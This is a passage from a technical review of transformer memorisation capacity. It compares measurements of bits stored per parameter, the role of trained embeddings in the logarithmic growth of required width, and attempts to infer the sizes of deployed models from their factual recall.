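The constructions prove that an MLP can store facts at close to the optimal rate, but not that training finds the same solution. Training seems to find a more efficient one. When Dugan and colleagues trained their encoder and decoder by gradient descent instead of calculating them, the result still needed about four times as many parameters as an ordinary trained MLP. The encoder-decoder structure itself may therefore waste some capacity.

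The constructions also don't explain the ratio of 2 bits per parameter. In the book experiment, the trained MLP had about 393,000 parameters. Choosing among 16,384 authors takes 14 bits, so the trained MLP stored a little over half a bit per parameter, and the hand-built one stored about half as much. Both may have been able to store more, and the parameter count excludes the embeddings, which were fixed in advance.

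In their test closest to a real language model, Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B as the model processed Wikipedia text. They then built layers to reproduce up to 16,384 of these input-output pairs. The size of the built layers grew at the predicted rate, so the construction works on real vectors despite their uneven geometry. But the pairs were samples of whatever the MLP was computing, not facts such as birthplaces, and the test did not examine how Qwen's own weights produce them. When the researchers repeated the test in a transformer block, they measured only training accuracy, so attention may have stored some of the pairs.

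In all of these experiments, the researchers also choose the keys, whereas a model in training has to learn its own. The model trained on one biography per person apparently retrieves Anya's employer with a vector that depends on her birth date and university. An MLP with a large margin for that vector would reliably complete her biography, even with some noise, but would still fail when a question gives only her name.

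## Later measurements that dispute the linear capacity law

Some later studies agree with Allen-Zhu and Li that a transformer's capacity is proportional to its size, but find a figure other than 2 bits per parameter. Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict this proportionality, because they find that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Most of the contradiction disappears if we count every parameter, including the embeddings.

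### Linear laws with other constants

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. No part of a random sequence helps to predict the rest, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising.

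Morris and colleagues trained models on data sets of increasing size and found that the number of bits a model memorised rose and then levelled off. They define capacity as the most bits a model memorised on any data set. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%.

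Several differences could explain why this figure is higher than 2. A biography of about 73 tokens contains only about 58 bits about the person. The model also has to learn the sentence templates, for which Allen-Zhu and Li give no credit, whereas every token of a random sequence counts. Training was also much longer. A model with 6.9 million parameters fills up at about 36,000 sequences, and in a million steps of 2,048 sequences it sees each of them more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures in Part 3.3. With 8 million sequences, which allowed only about 250 exposures each, one model stored about 45% less than its capacity. (Morris and colleagues write that Allen-Zhu and Li obtained their figure through quantisation, but it comes from the loss of 16-bit models.)

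Two other studies used random pairings. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), two-layer transformers learned to map each pair of numbers to a third number. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to data with random labels and again found that capacity grew almost linearly with model size, but with a much shallower slope.

| Measurement | Data | Bits per parameter |
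|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | Random pairs of numbers with answers | 2.9 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The constant clearly depends on the data, the model and the training, so an estimate based on it of how much a particular model can hold could be off by a factor of two or more.

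In an older study, *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured capacity in facts instead of bits. They used real facts, mostly from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. At a fixed number of passes over the data, capacity grew linearly with the number of non-embedding parameters. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

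They used a similar line for Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, to estimate that a model would need a trillion non-embedding parameters to memorise all of it in 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. The estimate would be lower with longer training, because capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes. The models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than 35 passes.

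Lu and colleagues also found that a model usually saved no capacity when one fact followed from another. Learning to name a company's legal representative, and also to name the company given the representative, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Learning the difference between two companies' longitudes likewise took as much capacity as learning an unrelated fact, even though the difference can be calculated from the longitudes. A model saved capacity only when two attributes of the same company were correlated, such as its type and the code for that type.

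### A width that grows with the logarithm of the facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies found linear growth because they trained their models too briefly and with poorly chosen settings. The paper uses triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), in which every entity and relation is a single token. Each data set has three relations, and a program picks the answer for each subject and relation at random from all the entities. A data set with 16,640 entities therefore has 49,920 facts.

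For each data set, they looked for the narrowest one-layer GPT-2 model that could learn every fact. They halved the width until training failed, then searched the widths between the last success and the first failure. Every training step used the whole data set, so a model could see each fact up to 40,000 times, once per step. They used an automatic search to choose the learning rate and other training settings, trying 60 combinations for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random seeds per combination.

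As the number of facts N rose about a thousandfold, from 45 to 49,920, the smallest sufficient width d rose only from 3.3 to 19, averaged over seeds. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Basareh and colleagues used a lack-of-fit F-test to compare this curve with others. The test compares a curve's distance from the average measurements with the spread between random seeds. A p-value below 0.05 means that the curve misses the averages by more than this spread can plausibly explain.

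| Form of the curve | p-value |
|---|---|
| Logarithm with an offset | 0.67 |
| Plain logarithm | 0.0009 |
| Power law, N^0.26 | 0.00003 |
| Straight line | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The test clearly rules out a width proportional to N. The case against a power law is weaker than its p-value implies, because the test rejects a power law only when data sets of more than 6,240 facts are included. Widths are also whole numbers, and rounding affects all three seeds alike, so the spread between seeds understates the uncertainty. But when the researchers instead searched for the largest data set that each width could hold, the logarithm with an offset was again the only form to pass the test.

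They also repeated the width experiment with the newer OLMo-3 architecture on up to 6,240 facts. For the largest set, OLMo-3 needed a width of only 6, compared with 14.3 for GPT-2. Over this range, the test rejected a straight line but could not distinguish between a logarithm and a power law.

Capacity grew less than proportionally with the number of layers. At a width of 8, a one-layer model could learn 730 facts, a four-layer model 2,560 and a sixteen-layer model 4,850. The test rejected linear growth but not logarithmic growth or a power law with an exponent of 0.65. Deeper models were harder to train and used most of the available training steps, so they might have learned more facts in a longer run.

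The required width depended heavily on the training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as N^0.75. The number of non-embedding parameters is proportional to the square of the width, so it grew as about N^1.5, faster than the linear law predicts.

Better settings also let the models exploit regularities in the data. In one data set, all relations were symmetric, so if Anya is Carlos's sibling, then Carlos is Anya's. In another, the third relation followed from the first two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, both data sets fit in narrower models than unstructured data of the same size. With the limited search, they needed the same width as unstructured data, which resembles Lu and colleagues' finding that derivable facts take as much capacity to store as new ones. Lu and colleagues' result may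 therefore reflect their training settings, though nobody has repeated their experiment with better ones.

The results on symmetric data show that a model can store both directions of a fact with less capacity than two unrelated facts need, at least when the two directions share a relation. This does not contradict the reversal curse, because training included both directions of every fact, so the model never had to infer a direction it had not seen.

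Capacity grew in much the same way when some facts appeared far more often than others. However, even the rarest fact appeared in every training step, so this test provides little evidence about facts that appear only a few times in training.

### Counting the embeddings

The comparison with the linear law depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh and colleagues express their main result in terms of the width d and the number of non-embedding parameters, which is 12d² + 15d for a one-layer model. But the model also has a trained embedding of d numbers for every entity and relation, so each new entity adds d parameters.

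In the data set with 49,920 facts, each fact requires choosing one of 16,640 entities, which takes about 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits in total. At a width of 19, the model has 4,617 non-embedding parameters. If these held all the facts, each would have to store about 152 bits, but a 32-bit number can hold only 32. By the counting argument behind Part 3.3, the non-embedding parameters could therefore hold at most about 148,000 bits, so at least 79% of the information must be in the embeddings.

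The embedding table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or 316,217 parameters, and the whole model has 320,834. Dividing 700,000 bits by this total gives 2.18 bits per parameter, which matches the figure Basareh and colleagues report. They find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all six data sets with at least 1,560 facts, and their tests favour a ratio that levels off as the data grows.

The logarithm itself follows from the linear law in this set-up. With n entities and three relations, there are 3n facts of log₂ n bits each. In a large data set, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding table, which has about nd of them. If each parameter stores c bits, then

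3n log₂ n ≈ cnd, so d ≈ (3/c) log₂ n.

Each entity adds its own row of parameters, and that row only has to store three answers, so the required width grows with the logarithm of the number of entities. The table below compares the measured widths with those calculated assuming exactly 2 bits per parameter, counting both embedding and non-embedding parameters.

| Facts | Measured width | Width at 2 bits per parameter | Bits per non-embedding parameter | Bits per parameter, all included |
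|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The same arithmetic explains most of the depth result. Models with sixteen layers stored 6.6 times as many facts as models with one layer, but each fact also took more bits because there were more entities to choose from. With embedding parameters included, the models stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth.

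Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a model of width 6 was enough, and about 99% of its parameters were embeddings. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, and only about a quarter of its parameters were embeddings. It had too few embeddings to hold the facts, so the rest of the model had to grow. The first model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8.

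Basareh and colleagues conclude that large language models may store substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. Their totals do not support this, since 2.2 bits per parameter is within the range that Allen-Zhu and Li already found. The evidence from Basareh and colleagues on training settings is more useful, because it shows that poor settings can make capacity appear to grow more slowly than it does.

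Longer training also seems unlikely to be the main reason for Morris and colleagues' higher figure, since Basareh and colleagues allowed 40,000 exposures and still measured about 2 bits per parameter. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Basareh and colleagues require every answer to be correct, while Morris and colleagues also count partial knowledge of data sets too large for the model to learn fully.

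Models can also store more than 2 bits per parameter. At a width of 6, OLMo-3 learned 6,240 facts with an embedding table of only about 12,500 numbers. That is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the model used a single table for input and output, as the GPT-2 model did, or 2.7 if it used two.

In bioS, as in ordinary text, names share tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so adding a person to the dataset adds no embeddings. Basareh and colleagues did not test how the required width grows in that case. If the linear law holds, the number of non-embedding parameters would have to grow in proportion to the information, and the width would have to grow roughly as the square root of the information.

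### Storing the answers in the name

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, also found logarithmic growth, and they explain how the embeddings can hold the facts. Nichani and colleagues' constructions use fixed random embeddings, so the attention or MLP weights must store every fact. If training can change the embeddings, Anya's embedding can contain the facts about her.

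Suppose there are N subjects and R relations, and every relation pairs each subject with a different answer from a shared list of N. Ravfogel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that a one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts with embeddings of length 6R log N + 1 and an MLP whose width grows as R log N. In their construction, each subject's embedding consists of R blocks, one for each relation. For example, one block of Anya's embedding contains a code for Princeton, and another contains a code for Communications. Each code needs only about log N numbers to be distinguishable from the other answers' codes.

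The MLP selects which block to pass on. When the question contains "birth city", it passes on the block for birth cities and drops the others, which it can do because ReLU can set the neurons for the unwanted blocks to zero. The MLP stores nothing about Anya, so it doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of people. Another version of the theorem needs no MLP and selects the block with one attention head per relation.

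Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their construction has about as many parameters in total as earlier ones. It needs less computation because the model looks up only the embeddings of the tokens in its prompt, whereas it has to multiply by all the weights of an ordinary MLP.

In their experiments, training found a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with trained embeddings learned every fact at a width of 128, while those with frozen random embeddings needed 512. They then fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and looked for the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy.

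| Embeddings | Hidden neurons in the MLP | Growth of the required width |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 64 | log N |
| Frozen | 64 | about N |
| Frozen | 4 times the width | about √N |

The frozen results fit the linear law. When the hidden layer is fixed at 64 neurons, the MLP's parameter count grows in proportion to the width, so the width must grow in proportion to the number of facts. When the hidden layer grows with the width, the parameter count grows with the square of the width, so the width only needs to grow with the square root of the number of facts.

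To test whether the MLP was a selector, the researchers froze a trained model and invented a new set of facts. They calculated new subject embeddings that encoded the new answers the way the old embeddings had encoded the old answers. Without further training, the MLP answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a probe could give, because an MLP that had stored the old facts would have been little help with the new ones.

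In models too narrow to learn everything (widths of 24 to 48, with 16 relations), 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as Anya's employer in place of her birth city. During the plateau early in training, the biography models instead give answers that fit the relation but belong to someone else. The narrow models could not make that kind of error, because every relation in their data has the same possible answers, so the relation alone does not narrow them down.

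This way of storing facts works only if each token's facts are few enough to fit in its embedding. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* trained only the embeddings and froze all other weights at random values. The resulting model memorised 5% of the number pairs, compared with 80% for a fully trained model. Each number occurred in hundreds of pairs, far too many for a 128-dimensional embedding. The frozen layers had also not been trained to select an answer.

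Multi-step questions raise the same problem. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, a model could store the answers to all two-step questions about x in x's embedding, but with R relations there are R² of them, and Rᵏ for k steps. Alternatively, its MLPs could look up each intermediate person, which in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction takes a width proportional to N × R. If the model writes down the wife's name first, it can look up her embedding, which needs to store only R answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a single layer is then enough for any number of steps, with embeddings whose length grows as R log N + k. This is another reason, besides those from the parity questions, why writing down an intermediate fact might help.

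Theorem 4.2 gives a matching lower bound for models that don't write down the steps. If D is the number of bits in one embedding and W the number in all the other weights, one part of the bound is

W + (N + R)D ≥ (R − 1)N log₂(N/e).

The left side is the model's total storage, including embeddings, and the right side is close to the information in the facts. Moving facts into the embeddings reduces W but does not change the total.

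In existing language models, the input embeddings cannot hold all the answers about a person, because names share tokens. Earlier layers would have to assemble the vector that contains the answers, and their weights would still have to store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five such models and could often read answers from the vector at the last token of a name, most accurately about 50% to 80% of the way through the layers. This suggests that a similar selection step could take place there, but they did not test it by intervention.

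### How √N parameters can be enough

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove a theorem in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that appears to allow much more than 2 bits per parameter. They show that a transformer can memorise the labels of N input sequences with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and that this number depends almost not at all on the length of the sequences. They also prove that no transformer can memorise every possible labelling with substantially fewer parameters.

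The theorem gives the number of parameters needed, not the number of bits. A deep enough network can decode a long list from the digits of a single parameter, but N yes-or-no labels still contain N bits, so √N parameters need about √N bits each.

For the 49,920 random facts, √N is about 223. To hold 700,000 bits, 223 parameters would need more than 3,100 bits each, whereas language models usually use 16 or 32 bits per parameter. The construction also needs a depth that grows roughly as √N, and it assumes that different token vectors are at least some minimum distance apart. Without that assumption, the number of parameters has to grow linearly with N, even with unlimited precision.

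Basareh and colleagues compare their result with this theorem and note that their non-embedding parameter count grows as (log N)², which is slower than √N. If their curve continued, the count would fall below √N at roughly a billion facts. That would not contradict Kajitsuka and Sato's lower bound, which treats the input vectors as given. When training can adjust the embeddings to the answers, the input vectors already contain part of the stored information.

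### Estimating the size of deployed models from what they know

If capacity is proportional to size, the facts a model can recall should indicate roughly how large it is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, uses this idea to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists.

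Bojie Li tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their accuracy against the logarithm of size. In the revised version of the paper, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and R² is 0.91. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from a line fitted to the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

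The first version, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by Sturb and LawrenceC, re-ran the analysis and found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. Wrong answers carried a penalty, so removing negative scores helped small models, which guess more often. The re-analysis also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect, for example because two researchers had the same name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

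In reply, Bojie Li showed that other reasonable choices of scoring and calibration models gave estimates between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters, and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 questions, and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This interval reflects how widely models scatter around the line, but not the uncertainty from the choice of scoring. Only two calibration models have a trillion parameters or more, so estimates for larger models are extrapolations.

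Refusals to answer also cause errors in the estimates. The method puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Bojie Li attributes such drops to newer models saying they don't know more often, and treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses well-known texts instead of factual questions and also presents its results as lower bounds.

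The good fit for open models is only indirect evidence for the linear capacity law. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is part of the argument for the method, but the calculation uses only the fitted line. The test's method of assigning questions to tiers also makes a logarithmic fit more likely. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not. The models that define the first five tiers differ in size by factors of about 4 to 15, so accuracy will tend to rise steadily with the logarithm of size.

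Among deployed mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the laboratory finding in Part 3.3 that such models stored facts across all their experts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the models' active sizes cover a narrow range, which lowers the R² for active size. In the original version, the typical prediction errors were much closer to each other than the R² values, at factors of 1.49 and 1.69.

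The other result is that, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones knew hardly any more than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on reasoning benchmarks rose quickly. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this finding in several ways and could not. A roughly fixed number of facts per parameter would produce this result, but so could models falling short of their capacity by a similar amount in every generation.

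A deployed model's knowledge depends on more than its size. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), model size and how often a topic appears in training data together explained about 60% of the variation in how well 16 dense models recalled scholarly references. Larger models mainly knew more about less-cited work and did little better on topics that smaller models already knew well. For 78 of Bojie Li's questions about institutions and places, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page. These results are consistent with the effect of exposure on capacity in Part 3.3.
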